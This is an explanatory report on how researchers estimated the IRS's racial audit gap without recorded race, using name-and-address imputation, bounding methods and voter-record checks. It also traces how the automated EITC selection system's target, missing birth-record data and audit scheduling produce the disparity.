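These comparisons rest on in-person audits, and the IRS is starting fewer audits of high earners. According to Taxgirl, it started about 58,000 audits of people with incomes above $400,000 in fiscal 2024, when its strategy was to focus on them, and about 43,000 a year later. Their share of all individual audit starts fell from 15 to 14 percent. Audit revenue fell from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion over the same period, according to CFO Brew. Much of that revenue came from audits that began earlier, and Boning and colleagues found that only 86 percent of an audit's revenue arrives within seven years, so most of the loss from the audits the IRS did not start in 2025 is probably still to come.

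## Estimating audit rates by race when race is not recorded

Tax returns report income, so an analyst can compare audit rates between income groups by counting. They do not report race, and the IRS does not take it from other agencies' records. To find out whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others, an analyst must first estimate which taxpayers are Black, then work out how much errors in those estimates distort the result.

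Earlier researchers compared audit rates across places. Elzayn and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Bloomquist estimated audit rates by county. Most taxpayers in the ten most heavily audited counties were Black, and most in the ten least audited were not. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the inspector general found in 2021 that the IRS did significantly more EITC audits, proportionally, in Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. But a high audit rate in a mostly Black county may mean either that the IRS often audits its Black residents or that it often audits everyone there.

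The chance to study individual returns came after President Biden ordered federal agencies in 2021 to assess how their programmes affect racial equity. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), Treasury economists then worked with Stanford researchers, who could analyse the returns in anonymous form. Elzayn and colleagues used the individual returns for tax year 2014, the latest year for which nearly all audits had finished, and the roughly 780,000 operational audits of them. They wanted to measure the racial audit gap, D, which is the audit rate of Black taxpayers minus that of non-Black taxpayers:

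D = P(audit | Black) − P(audit | not Black)

### From names and addresses to probabilities

The first step was to estimate the probability that each filer is Black, using a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. It combines a person's first name, surname and census block group, an area that usually has 600 to 3,000 residents. On joint returns, Elzayn and colleagues used only the primary filer. With F for first name, S for surname and G for the block group, Bayes' rule gives

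P(Black | F, S, G) = P(F | Black) · P(S | Black) · P(G | Black) · P(Black) / [the same product for Black + the same product for non-Black]

The rule is easier to follow as odds. Suppose 40 percent of people with a filer's surname are Black, so the odds that the filer is Black are 2 to 3. If the filer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the odds double to 4 to 3. If Black people are also three times as likely as others to live in the filer's block group, the odds triple to 12 to 3, or an 80 percent chance that the filer is Black.

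Multiplying the clues in this way is correct only if they are independent within each race. Among Black people, knowing someone's first name must not help predict their surname or neighbourhood, and the same must hold among everyone else. But members of a Nigerian American community may share distinctive first names and surnames and also live near one another, so the method would count the same information three times. Elzayn and colleagues call the assumption strong and think it probably fails in practice. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a partial fix proposed by Greengard and Gelman, which uses state voter files to count how often each surname occurs in each place instead of assuming that the two are independent.

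The first-name data came from mortgage applications and covered the 4,250 most common names. The surname data came from the 2010 census and covered about 162,000 names. Elzayn and colleagues had all three clues for 73 percent of returns and used whichever they had for the rest. For the 0.2 percent of returns with no clues, they used the national share of Black people. They counted Hispanic and multiracial people as non-Black because the name data are coded that way.

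Filers' average estimated probability of being Black was 12.2 percent, the same as the Black share of the population in 2014. The estimate was 10 percent or less for 77 percent of filers and 90 percent or more for 4.4 percent, with nearly a fifth in between.

Labelling everyone with more than a 50 percent probability of being Black as Black and then counting audits would be simpler, but the labels would often be wrong. When Elzayn and colleagues tried this on voters whose race they knew, the cutoff correctly labelled 68 percent of the Black filers and mislabelled 9 percent of the others. Because there are far more of the others, about a third of the people labelled as Black were not. In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), a study that includes mortgage data, labelling people by a cutoff overstated the racial gap by an amount that depended on the cutoff, while weighting people by their probabilities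 understated it. Elzayn and colleagues kept the probabilities and used them in two ways.

### Two estimates from the same probabilities

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 returns, and names and addresses sort them into two groups.

| Chance that the filer is Black | Returns | Audits | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,000 | 32 | 0.4% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 24 | 1.2% |

The weighted estimate divides each return between the races. A return with a 5 percent chance counts as 0.05 of a Black filer and 0.95 of a non-Black filer. The number of Black filers is then 8,000 × 0.05 + 2,000 × 0.80 = 2,000, and their audits number 32 × 0.05 + 24 × 0.80 = 20.8, an audit rate of 1.04 percent. The 8,000 non-Black filers have the other 35.2 audits, a rate of 0.44 percent. The estimated gap is 0.60 percentage points. If b is a filer's probability of being Black, and Y is 1 for an audited return and 0 for any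 other, the calculation is

weighted gap = Σ bY / Σ b − Σ (1 − b)Y / Σ (1 − b)

The regression estimate comes from a straight line through the two groups' audit rates. Between the groups, the probability of being Black rises by 75 percentage points and the audit rate by 0.8 points. If the probability rose from 0 to 100 percent, the audit rate would rise by 0.8 / 0.75, or 1.07 points. The line gives an audit rate of 0.35 percent for someone who is certainly not Black and 1.41 percent for someone who certainly is.

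Both estimates use the same slope. The weighted gap always equals the regression gap multiplied by

Var(b) / [b̄(1 − b̄)]

where b̄ is the average probability and Var(b) is its variance. In the example this is 0.09 / 0.16, or 0.5625, and 1.07 × 0.5625 gives 0.60. If names and addresses revealed race perfectly, every probability would be 0 or 1, the multiplier would equal 1 and the two estimates would agree. The vaguer the probabilities, the further apart they are. Agreement between them on the direction of the gap is therefore not a second piece of evidence, since one can never be positive while the other is negative.

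### When the true gap lies between them

The weighted estimate is exactly right if filers with the same estimated probability face the same audit rate whatever their actual race. In the 80 percent group, for instance, the IRS would have to audit 1.2 percent of the Black filers (about 1,600) and 1.2 percent of the others (about 400). The regression estimate is exactly right if the audit rate depends only on actual race, so that a Black filer with a 5 percent estimate faces the same risk as a Black filer with an 80 percent estimate.

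Neither condition is realistic, but Elzayn and colleagues proved how far each estimate misses if its condition fails. With B equal to 1 for a Black filer and 0 for anyone else,

weighted gap = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

regression gap = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The covariance in the first line is positive on average if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black filers more often. The covariance in the second is positive on average if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. If both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low, the regression estimate is too high, and the true gap lies between them.

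Elzayn and colleagues give reasons to expect this. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried EITC claimants are probably more likely to be audited because they may find it harder to pass the tests for claiming a child. Names and addresses capture only part of that difference. Some research also finds that Black people with more distinctively Black names are worse off on average, and audit rates fall as income rises over part of the income range.

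The invented returns are consistent with many possible patterns of audits. In the first set of audits below, both covariances are positive. In the second, Black filers with low estimated probabilities of being Black face the highest audit rate, so the second covariance is negative.

| Filers | Number | Audits, both conditions hold | Audits, second condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 5% group | 400 | 4 (1.00%) | 8 (2.00%) |
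| Non-Black, 5% group | 7,600 | 28 (0.37%) | 24 (0.32%) |
| Black, 80% group | 1,600 | 22 (1.38%) | 23 (1.44%) |
| Non-Black, 80% group | 400 | 2 (0.50%) | 1 (0.25%) |
| True gap | | 0.93 points | 1.24 points |

In both cases, the analyst sees 32 audits in one group and 24 in the other, and calculates gaps of 0.60 and 1.07 points. The true gap is inside that range in one case and above it in the other. If the analyst assumes nothing about the covariances, the gap could be anywhere from −0.7 points, if none of the 56 audits went to Black filers, to 2.8 points, if all of them did. Elzayn and colleagues report that, with an existing method that makes no such assumptions, they could not determine which race the IRS audits more. Their result therefore depends on the two conditions.

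### Checking the conditions against voter records

To test the conditions, Elzayn and colleagues needed people whose race they knew. North Carolina required voters to state their race until 1993 and has made the question optional since. Treasury economists matched its voter records to tax returns by name and address, and found a unique match for about 2.5 million people, or 47 percent of the state's taxpayers.

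In tests on 1.6 million of these returns, both covariances were positive for filers as a whole and for EITC claimants, and these results are very unlikely to be due to chance. Among people who did not claim the credit, the second covariance was close to zero and the test could not establish its sign, so the regression estimate may be lower than the true gap for them. The same problem arose for married couples who claimed the credit and for some higher-income groups.

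The records also show the true gap among matched voters, so the estimates can be compared with it directly. The estimates in this table use probabilities that Elzayn and colleagues first corrected against the voters' stated race.

| Matched North Carolina filers | Weighted estimate | True gap | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |
| EITC claimants | 1.2 points | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |
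| Everyone else | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

This is good evidence for the method, though only for registered voters in one state whose records matched. Elzayn and colleagues also weighted the sample to resemble taxpayers nationwide, which raised the true gap to about 1.3 points overall and 2.4 among EITC claimants. Both figures fall within the national ranges, but this check is not fully independent, because the weights also make the sample's audit rate match the national rate.

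### The size and location of the gap

Raw audit rates for 2014 returns rose with the estimated chance that the filer was Black. The IRS audited 0.39 percent of filers whose estimated chance was under 5 percent, 0.90 percent of those in the group just above 50 percent, and 1.99 percent of those above 95 percent. Elzayn and colleagues used this relationship to estimate an audit rate for each race.

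| Tax year 2014 | Black, weighted | Non-Black, weighted | Black, regression | Non-Black, regression | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All returns | 1.24% | 0.43% | 1.71% | 0.36% | 0.81 to 1.34 |
| EITC claimants | 2.99% | 1.04% | 3.73% | 0.85% | 1.95 to 2.89 |
| Everyone else | 0.40% | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.29% | 0.10 to 0.18 |

Dividing these rates gives the overall ratio of 2.9 to 4.7. Among EITC claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Among taxpayers who did not claim the credit, the ratio was about 1.3 to 1.6. Black taxpayers filed about 12 percent of all returns, and the overall rates imply that they received between 29 and 40 percent of the audits.

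Elzayn and colleagues also used a linear program to find the smallest and largest gaps that fit both the data and the two conditions. The results, 0.81 and 1.35 percentage points, were almost identical to the original estimates. More complex calculations with the same information would therefore not narrow the range, though better information about race might.

Nearly all of the gap comes from audits by mail. In-person audits contribute only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points. About 70 percent of the gap comes from audits that the IRS opens before it pays the refund. Among EITC claimants, the Dependent Database accounts for 78.5 percent of the gap, slightly more than its 74 percent share of their audits.

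Black taxpayers faced higher audit rates across the income range, but the gap was largest at incomes low enough to qualify for the EITC. Among claimants, unmarried men fared worst. According to working-paper figures reported by Stanford HAI, the audit rate for single men claiming dependants was 7.73 percent if they were Black and 3.46 percent if they were not. For single men without dependants, the rates were 5.66 and 2 percent. A single Black father who claimed the credit was nearly 20 times as likely to be audited as a married non-Black claimant filing jointly. These rates are weighted estimates for small groups and are less certain than the overall gap, but they show how unevenly audits fall even among people claiming the same benefit.

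### Dividing the gap into parts

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often than other taxpayers, and the IRS audits claimants more often than non-claimants. This would produce a racial gap in audit rates even if the IRS audited Black and non-Black claimants at the same rate. But it also audits Black claimants more often than other claimants. How much of the gap is attributed to each factor depends on the method used to divide it.

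By the weighted estimates, 32 percent of Black taxpayers and 17 percent of others claim the credit. The audit rate gap among claimants is 1.95 percentage points. Multiplying that gap by the Black claiming rate attributes 0.63 points, or 78 percent of the total gap, to differences among claimants. Using the non-Black claiming rate attributes 0.34 points, or 41 percent. The 0.30-point difference between these results arises only because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS also audits them more when they do, so an analyst could attribute it to either cause.

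Elzayn and colleagues prefer a third calculation, which compares each race's audit rate with the average for all claimants and weights the difference by that race's claiming rate.

| Claiming rate used as the weight | Audit rates among EITC claimants | Audit rates among everyone else | More frequent EITC claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each race's own | 70–73% | 8–9% | 20–21% |
| Black taxpayers' | 78–83% | 7–8% | 10–14% |
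| Non-Black taxpayers' | 32–41% | 10% | 48–57% |

Each cell shows a range because the weighted and regression estimates differ. Differences among claimants account for 32 to 83 percent of the gap. They matter under every method, but the evidence does not establish that they account for most of the gap. Elzayn and colleagues called them "the main source" of the disparity in their 2023 working paper and "an important driver" in the published version, which is easier to defend.

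The choice affects which remedy looks strongest. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* (2023) cites the working paper's estimate that 78 percent of the gap came from differences in audit rates between Black and non-Black EITC claimants, and notes that this points towards equalising those rates. It also cites a preliminary analysis by Hertz, an IRS economist and co-author of the Elzayn study, and colleagues, which found that auditing EITC claimants at the same rate as everyone else would shrink the gap by just as much.

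A rough calculation with the weighted figures supports them. If the IRS audited Black and non-Black EITC claimants at the same rate and changed nothing else, the gap would fall from 0.81 percentage points to about 0.24. If it audited claimants and non-claimants at the same rate, with the same total number of audits and the same racial ratio within each group, the gap would fall to about 0.33. Either change would remove more than half of the gap. The first looks like a correction to a scoring model, and the second looks like a decision about how many EITC audits to do.

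### Errors in the estimated race

The bounds rely on the probabilities being accurate, meaning that about 30 percent of people with a 30 percent estimate are Black. This was only roughly true in North Carolina, where a 10-point rise in the estimated probability went with a rise of about 8.3 points in the share of people who said they were Black. Elzayn and colleagues corrected for this and tried several other ways of estimating race.

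| How the probabilities were estimated | Weighted gap | Regression gap |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Only returns with both names and a block group | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Adding income and marital status | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| Corrected against North Carolina voters | 0.77 | 1.62 |
| Corrected against voters weighted to resemble the country | 0.74 | 1.54 |
| Address only | 0.70 | 1.74 |

The address-only version matters most for the argument about independence because it doesn't assume that names and places are unrelated. It uses only the share of Black residents in the block group. Its range is wider because an address alone predicts race less accurately, but the gap remains large. The alternatives together suggest a gap between 0.7 and 1.7 points. The headline range of 0.81 to 1.34 is narrower than the evidence supports, especially at the upper end.

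Sampling error adds a little more uncertainty. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the weighted gap, 0.81 to 0.82 points, is implausibly narrow because it treats the name and address data as exact. Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates*, warn that ordinary standard errors create false confidence for this reason. When Elzayn and colleagues repeatedly resampled the taxpayers along with the first-name and address data, the interval widened to 0.73 to 0.91 points for the weighted estimate and 1.17 to 1.46 for the regression estimate, both well above zero.

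In *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation* (2025), the same three researchers, Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, tested the estimated probabilities against tax data linked to people's recorded race and ethnicity. They found a "majoritarian bias": the method overstates the chance that non-White people are White, so it understates differences between White and non-White taxpayers in who receives the EITC. This finding concerns receipt of the credit, not audits, so it does not directly apply to the audit gap. But it agrees with a hint in the North Carolina data that the method underestimates how many EITC claimants are Black, and it does not support the idea that errors in the race estimates created the audit gap.

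Elzayn and colleagues cite a 2024 working paper by the same team that matched a national sample of people in certain tax-subsidised apartments to tax data. It independently confirmed that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at a higher rate. These tenants differ from taxpayers in general, so the paper is stronger evidence that the gap exists than of its size.

The voter files are a weaker point because they leave out people who are not registered, and North Carolina may not resemble other states. Elzayn and colleagues repeated the covariance tests with 2023 voter records from Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, South Carolina and Tennessee and got similar results, although they could match only 23 to 39 percent of taxpayers there. All seven states are in the South, so these tests would not detect a different relationship between names, neighbourhoods and audits in, say, Illinois or California.

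### Other years and other groups

Elzayn and colleagues found weighted estimates of the gap for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018 comparable to those for 2014, both for all taxpayers and for EITC claimants. According to the Congressional Research Service, IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel said in 2023 that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers at higher rates than their population share would suggest. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) says that later IRS and Treasury research, also using estimated race, confirmed the disparities. Studies that use the same imputation method could share its errors, so their agreement is less reassuring than the check against tenants' recorded race.

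Much less is known about other groups. The Congressional Research Service wrote in November 2023 that no study had publicly presented separate audit rates for non-Black taxpayers of different races. Elzayn and colleagues compare Black taxpayers with everyone else, a group that combines White, Hispanic, Asian and Native American people. If the IRS audits Hispanic taxpayers at a higher rate than White taxpayers, for example, the combined rate would not show that disparity, and the measured gap would be smaller than the one between Black and White taxpayers.

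The IRS told TIGTA that the birth records it uses to verify claims for children are more often incomplete for Black and Hispanic fathers than for White fathers, which is a reason to check whether audit rates differ by race. The agency could produce those rates, because its research division already estimates each taxpayer's probability of belonging to each of six racial and ethnic categories.

Elzayn and colleagues' estimates also stop at 2018, before the IRS cut the number of EITC audits and changed the model that selects them. Fewer audits of claimants should reduce the gap in percentage points, since most of it comes from racial differences in audit rates among claimants or from Black taxpayers' higher rate of claiming the credit. But the ratio between Black and non-Black taxpayers' audit rates could stay the same or grow. By May 2025 the IRS had done a preliminary analysis of racial disparities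 in audits chosen by the new model. It told TIGTA that reporting findings would be premature until most of those audits had closed.

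## Finding out why a race-blind system audits one group more

The Dependent Database, an automated system that does not use data on race, selects most of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) returns that the IRS audits. Prejudice among individual examiners therefore cannot explain much of the racial audit gap among people who claim the credit. The explanation has to come from the data the system does use and from what the IRS built it to find.

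### Unequal treatment and unequal outcome

Elzayn and colleagues define unequal treatment as auditing people at different rates when they file identical returns and differ only in race. A system with no data on race cannot do that, but it can still produce an unequal outcome because the entries it relies on may differ, on average, between races.

Suppose the IRS audits 5 percent of unmarried claimants whose claim for a child it cannot confirm, and 1 percent of all other claimants. If 40 percent of Black claimants and 20 percent of non-Black claimants are in the first group, the IRS audits 2.6 percent of Black claimants and 1.8 percent of non-Black claimants. Two people with the same return face the same audit risk, but the risk for Black claimants as a group is 44 percent higher.

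A model that leaves out race can still use facts that differ on average between races, such as marital status, the number of children claimed and the completeness of a child's birth record, without anyone intending a racial effect. The law review article *Do Black Taxpayers Matter* (2024) describes EITC audits as the product of formally neutral rules with very unequal effects.

If an analyst held constant every entry the system uses, race would have no separate effect on selection, because the system selects returns using only those entries. That result would not show why those entries lead to audits or whether they should. Elzayn and colleagues therefore focused on the system's goal and its mistakes. Their reasoning about unequal treatment applies to automated EITC audits. They cannot rule out unequal treatment in audits of higher earners, because staff may choose some of them.

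### Income, family type and tax preparers

The IRS might audit Black claimants more often because they have lower incomes, have more children or are more likely to pay someone to prepare their returns. To check this, Elzayn and colleagues compared Black and non-Black claimants within groups that were alike in these respects, using both the weighted and the regression estimates of race.

| Claimants compared within the same | Gap in points, weighted | Gap in points, regression |
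|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Income level and type of business income | 1.63 | 2.38 |
| Marital status, sex and number of dependants | 1.64 | 2.41 |
| Use of a tax preparer | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| All of these | 1.42 | 2.09 |

Together, these characteristics account for about 28 percent of the gap. Using a preparer makes no difference, even though IRS research points to preparers as a cause. *Research finds algorithms, unscrupulous preparers behind audit bias*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports a June 2023 talk by Hertz, the IRS economist. Preparers the agency had identified as unscrupulous filed 17 million of the 160 million returns in 2019, including about 6 million of the 26 million that claimed the EITC. Without those returns, the racial gap shrinks by about 21 percent.

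The two findings are compatible. Many people of every race pay for tax help, so the fact that a filer paid is weak evidence about the return. But Hertz found that unscrupulous preparers draw their clients disproportionately from minority communities. If such a preparer invents a deduction or claims a child who does not qualify, the client faces the audit and owes the money.

Another possibility is that Black claimants' returns more often contain errors that no tax agency could ignore, such as a child who also appears on someone else's return. When Elzayn and colleagues left out audits that began with a duplicate claim for a child, the weighted gap fell only from 1.95 to 1.89 points. They also built tiny models that each used a single entry, and found no entry that was both far better than the rest at finding errors and produced a far larger gap.

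### Comparing people who underreport the same amount

If Black claimants underreported more tax, a system that selected large errors would audit them more often. To test this despite the selective labels problem, Elzayn and colleagues combined operational audits with random research audits, using Bayes' rule. For people of race j who underreport an amount k,

P(audit | j, k) = P(k | audit, j) × P(audit | j) / P(k | j)

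For each racial group, the share of audited claimants who underreported by a given amount comes from operational audits, the overall audit rate comes from the estimates by race, and the share of all claimants who underreported by that amount comes from research audits. Suppose the IRS audits 3 percent of Black claimants. If 12 percent of the Black claimants it audits underreported by $2,000 to $3,000, but only 8 percent of all Black claimants did, the audit rate for Black claimants who underreported by that amount is 0.12 × 3 / 0.08, or 4.5 percent.

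The researchers put claimants who underreported nothing in one group and divided the rest into ten equal groups by the amount they underreported. Black claimants were more concentrated in the higher groups. But within every group, the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants, and in many groups the difference was large. Unequal amounts of underreporting therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

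The operational audits weaken this comparison because a default audit generally counts as underreporting whether or not the claim was valid. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond to the agency's letters. Some accurate Black claimants may therefore appear in the groups with higher underreporting, which would exaggerate the racial difference there and understate it among accurate returns.

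### Credits or total underreporting

The IRS audited only 1.45 percent of EITC claimants, so the gap depends on who ranks at the very top. Elzayn and colleagues simulated audit selection using only research audits, which avoids mixing the two kinds of data. They treated the claimants in the research sample as the whole population, ranked them in different ways and selected the top 1.45 percent for simulated audits.

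One ranking used total underreporting, while the other used only the amount people overclaimed on three refundable credits: the EITC, the Additional Child Tax Credit for parents, and the American Opportunity Tax Credit for college costs. The federal government classes all three as high-priority programmes prone to large improper payments.

For each prediction target, the researchers ran an oracle and a random forest. The forest used income, deductions and flags for possible violations of the rules on dependants, but not race, sex, age or location. They trained it five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the returns for testing, so that no return's prediction came from a model trained on that return.

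| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual selection, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | 1.96 |
| Oracle, total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | −0.89 |
| Model, total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | −1.26 |
| Oracle, overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | 1.08 |
| Model, overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | 1.75 |

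Ranking claimants by total underreporting would reverse the gap, and Black claimants would face fewer audits than others. This held at every audit rate tested, from 0.1 to 3 percent, with both perfect knowledge and realistic predictions. Thomson Reuters' *How the Tax World Has Responded to Stanford's Study* quotes Goldin, one of the study's authors, calling this "the opposite of what we see today." Ranking by overclaimed credits produces a gap in the same direction as the real one. These results are weighted estimates, and the regression estimates show larger gaps in the same directions.

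Two invented returns show why the target matters. On the first, a woman claims a nephew who lived with her for only five months of the year. She loses a $5,000 credit and owes nothing else. On the second, a contractor hides $90,000 of profit and reports so little income that he appears to qualify for the EITC. He loses a $3,000 credit and owes $25,000 in tax on the hidden profit. The law caps each credit, so the amount he can overclaim is limited however much income he hides. An agency that ranks returns by overclaimed credits therefore audits the woman first, although the contractor owes more than five times as much.

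The returns selected in the simulations follow this pattern. In the table below, "head of household" is a filing status that lowers taxes for unmarried people who keep a home for a child or another dependant.

| Returns selected by | Oracle, total | Model, total | Oracle, credits | Model, credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average underreporting | $22,578 | $10,164 | $9,595 | $5,952 |
| Average credit overclaim | $3,909 | $2,174 | $8,191 | $5,144 |
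| Wrongly claimed a dependant | 27.1% | 3.6% | 79.8% | 33.1% |
| Wrongly filed as head of household | 17.7% | 4.3% | 71.3% | 61.8% |
| Underreported business income | 85.7% | 83.9% | 27.0% | 31.4% |

Audits chosen by the model that predicted total underreporting found more money on average than audits chosen by the oracle for credits, even though the oracle made no mistakes. An agency that wants to recover the most tax from EITC claimants would therefore do better to select audits by predicted total underreporting, though this comparison leaves out the higher cost of business audits.

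The errors that each target brings to the top are not spread evenly between races.

| Share of EITC claimants who | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly claimed a dependant | 26.6% | 16.3% |
| Wrongly filed as head of household | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Underreported any business income | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Were in the top tenth of business underreporters | 1.03% | 1.97% |
| Were in the top hundredth of business underreporters | 0.05% | 0.21% |

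Underreporting business income is almost as common among Black claimants as among others, but the largest amounts are mostly underreported by non-Black claimants, who are about twice as likely to be in the top tenth of business underreporters and about four times as likely to be in the top hundredth. Choosing audits by total underreporting picks out this small group, while choosing them by overclaimed credits picks out people who wrongly claimed a child.

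### Evidence that the real system targets credits

The simulations matter mainly if the IRS selects returns based on credits, and Elzayn and colleagues give three reasons to think it does. Government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who do not qualify for refundable credits. The simulated credit model, which largely uses the data available to the IRS, produces a gap of 1.75 points, close to the actual 1.96. And the IRS's real audits of claimants are strongly associated with the simulated model's predictions of credit overclaims but much less with its predictions of total underreporting.

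The similar gaps are the weakest of these reasons, because different methods can produce the same gap by selecting different people. The association with real audits is better evidence because it concerns the returns the IRS chose. Hertz also said in his 2023 talk that the agency's focus on preventing EITC overclaims affects how many EITC claimants it audits and which ones, and that both effects raise audit rates for Black taxpayers.

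The IRS's focus on overclaimed credits is a policy choice. According to Elzayn and colleagues, Congress doesn't require the agency to put them ahead of other kinds of underreporting. They compare the problem to a health care algorithm studied by Obermeyer and others in 2019, which produced racial disparities because it predicted patients' medical spending instead of their health. In both cases, an organisation's choice of what to predict affected one race more than another.

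### Family structure and the rules for claiming children

Elzayn and colleagues suggest that Black claimants make more errors in claiming children partly because they are less likely to be married, and the credit's rules treat unmarried couples differently from married ones. They did not investigate the cause.

Suppose a man lives with his girlfriend and her six-year-old son and pays most of the bills. He cannot claim the boy for the EITC because they are not related. If the couple married, the boy would become his stepson and the man could claim him, even if nothing else about the household changed. The researchers also cite a 2022 study by Michelmore and Pilkauskas, which found that Black children are more likely to live in families whose tax situation is complex or ambiguous.

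A selection system that looks for invalid claims for children will therefore find more of them among Black families, even if Black parents are no less honest than others. Congress writes the rules for these claims, but the IRS decides how much of its audit capacity to devote to enforcing them.

GAO lists other possible reasons why some groups make more errors. These groups may rely more on complicated provisions such as the EITC, have less access to good tax preparers or the internet, or face language barriers. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributes to the difference between Black and non-Black claimants.

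### Errors in prediction

The choice of target explains only part of the gap. Selecting audits with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits would produce a gap of 1.08 points, but the actual gap is 1.96. Racial differences in audit rates also remain when Elzayn and colleagues compare people who overclaimed similar amounts of credits. So Black claimants receive more audits than they would if selection perfectly tracked credit errors.

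The simulated credit model helps to explain this, because it makes more of one kind of mistake with Black claimants. Let c be the share of a group that the oracle would audit, ν the share of those people whom the model misses, and π the share of everyone else whom the model selects. Then

audit rate = c(1 − ν) + (1 − c)π

| Simulated credit model | Black claimants | Non-Black claimants |
|---|---|---|
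| On the oracle's list (c) | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| On the list but missed by the model (ν) | 71.5% | 82.3% |
| Not on the list but selected by the model (π) | 2.24% | 0.89% |

For Black claimants, the first part of the formula is 0.66 percent and the second is 2.18 percent, which add up to the 2.84 percent audit rate. For non-Black claimants, the parts are 0.22 and 0.88 percent. The second parts differ by about 1.3 points, so that much of the model's 1.75-point gap comes from people whom the oracle would not have selected.

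Many of the model's mistakes were audits of people who had overclaimed, but by less than others who were not audited. The oracle's list contains only the largest overclaims, and about 86 percent of the returns the model selected did overclaim a credit.

Elzayn and colleagues also explain why the model's gap of 1.75 points is larger than the oracle's gap of 1.08. The model mistakenly selects Black claimants at a higher rate, which adds 1.33 points, and misses their overclaims at a lower rate, which adds 0.13. Mistakes of both kinds also weaken the link between true overclaims and audits, which subtracts 0.80. Together, these effects account for the 0.67-point difference.

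Mistakes like these can happen when a model lacks a fact it needs. Suppose 100 unmarried men each claim a child, and 30 of the claims are wrong. If the data doesn't show where the children live, the model gives all 100 men about the same score. If that score is above the cutoff, the 70 men with valid claims face audits too. A group with more men in this position will have more mistaken audits, even though the model treats each man alike.

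Elzayn and colleagues looked for the same problem in the IRS's own system. They took the Dependent Database's measure of the risk that a taxpayer has wrongly claimed a child and compared it with the results of research audits of claimants with dependants.

| Dependent Database's child-claim measure | Black claimants | Non-Black claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims wrongly marked high-risk | 5% | 3% |
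| Invalid claims not marked high-risk | 76% | 84% |

Both differences push towards more audits of Black claimants. The measure is more likely to flag a Black claimant than a non-Black one, whether the claim is valid or invalid. It also misses at least three-quarters of invalid claims in each group.

The same data can support a more favourable view of the measure. It marked about 11 percent of Black claimants and 6 percent of the others as high-risk. Among those marked, roughly 64 percent of the Black claimants and half of the others had made an invalid claim, though these shares come from rounded figures. So a high-risk mark was at least as reliable for Black claimants as for the others.

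Both descriptions are accurate. When one group makes more errors, an imperfect score generally cannot be equally reliable for both groups and also flag the same share of accurate filers in each. People who disagree about whether the measure is fair or biased may be looking at the same table, and only better information about who has a valid claim can narrow their disagreement.

### Missing fathers, old scores and weekly targets

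Birth records are missing some of that information. In 2014 they lacked the father's Social Security number for 53.6 percent of Black claimants' returns with children and 36.9 percent of other claimants' returns. Mothers' numbers were missing at nearly the same rate for both groups, 15.0 and 15.5 percent. Elzayn and colleagues point out that a father is more likely to appear on the birth certificate if the mother is married when the child is born.

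When a father's number is missing, he has no record that confirms his claim. The mother should be little affected, because her own number is usually there. This fits the pattern of audits, in which the racial gap is largest among unmarried men who claim children. Hertz said that errors in working out family relationships from incomplete data appear to raise the audit risk of Black claimants relative to others. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity reported in 2024 that the IRS had identified the missing data as one cause of the gap and was making progress filling it in.

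The evidence on birth records is still indirect. Elzayn and colleagues show that the records are less complete for Black fathers and that Black fathers face more audits, but they cannot publish how much weight the system gives to a father missing from the record. They also have no direct evidence on whether errors in the custody registry differ by race.

The system used sex as an input, but not race. GAO found that some of the Dependent Database's risk scores differ by sex and that the IRS had not updated them since the system began in 2001. A man and a woman with otherwise identical returns could therefore receive different scores, which is unequal treatment in the strict sense. The IRS manual forbids discrimination by sex. The IRS's 2001 documents assessing the system's rules don't include a reason for choosing them, although officials told GAO that they had regularly evaluated the rules'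 performance since then.

If men receive the higher scores, the scores would widen the racial gap, because the gap is largest among unmarried men. But the scores are unlikely to be its main cause, because the simulated credit model did not use sex and still produced a gap of 1.75 points.

Hertz also said that the scoring model had aged, and he thought updating it might both raise more money and reduce the racial gap. He added that the IRS set weekly targets for the number of audits, and in some weeks it had to go too far down the ranking to meet them, selecting returns that were less likely to be worth auditing. This appears to have added to the racial gap. According to Hertz, better scheduling has largely fixed the problem. The way an agency fills its workload can therefore create a disparity outside the model.

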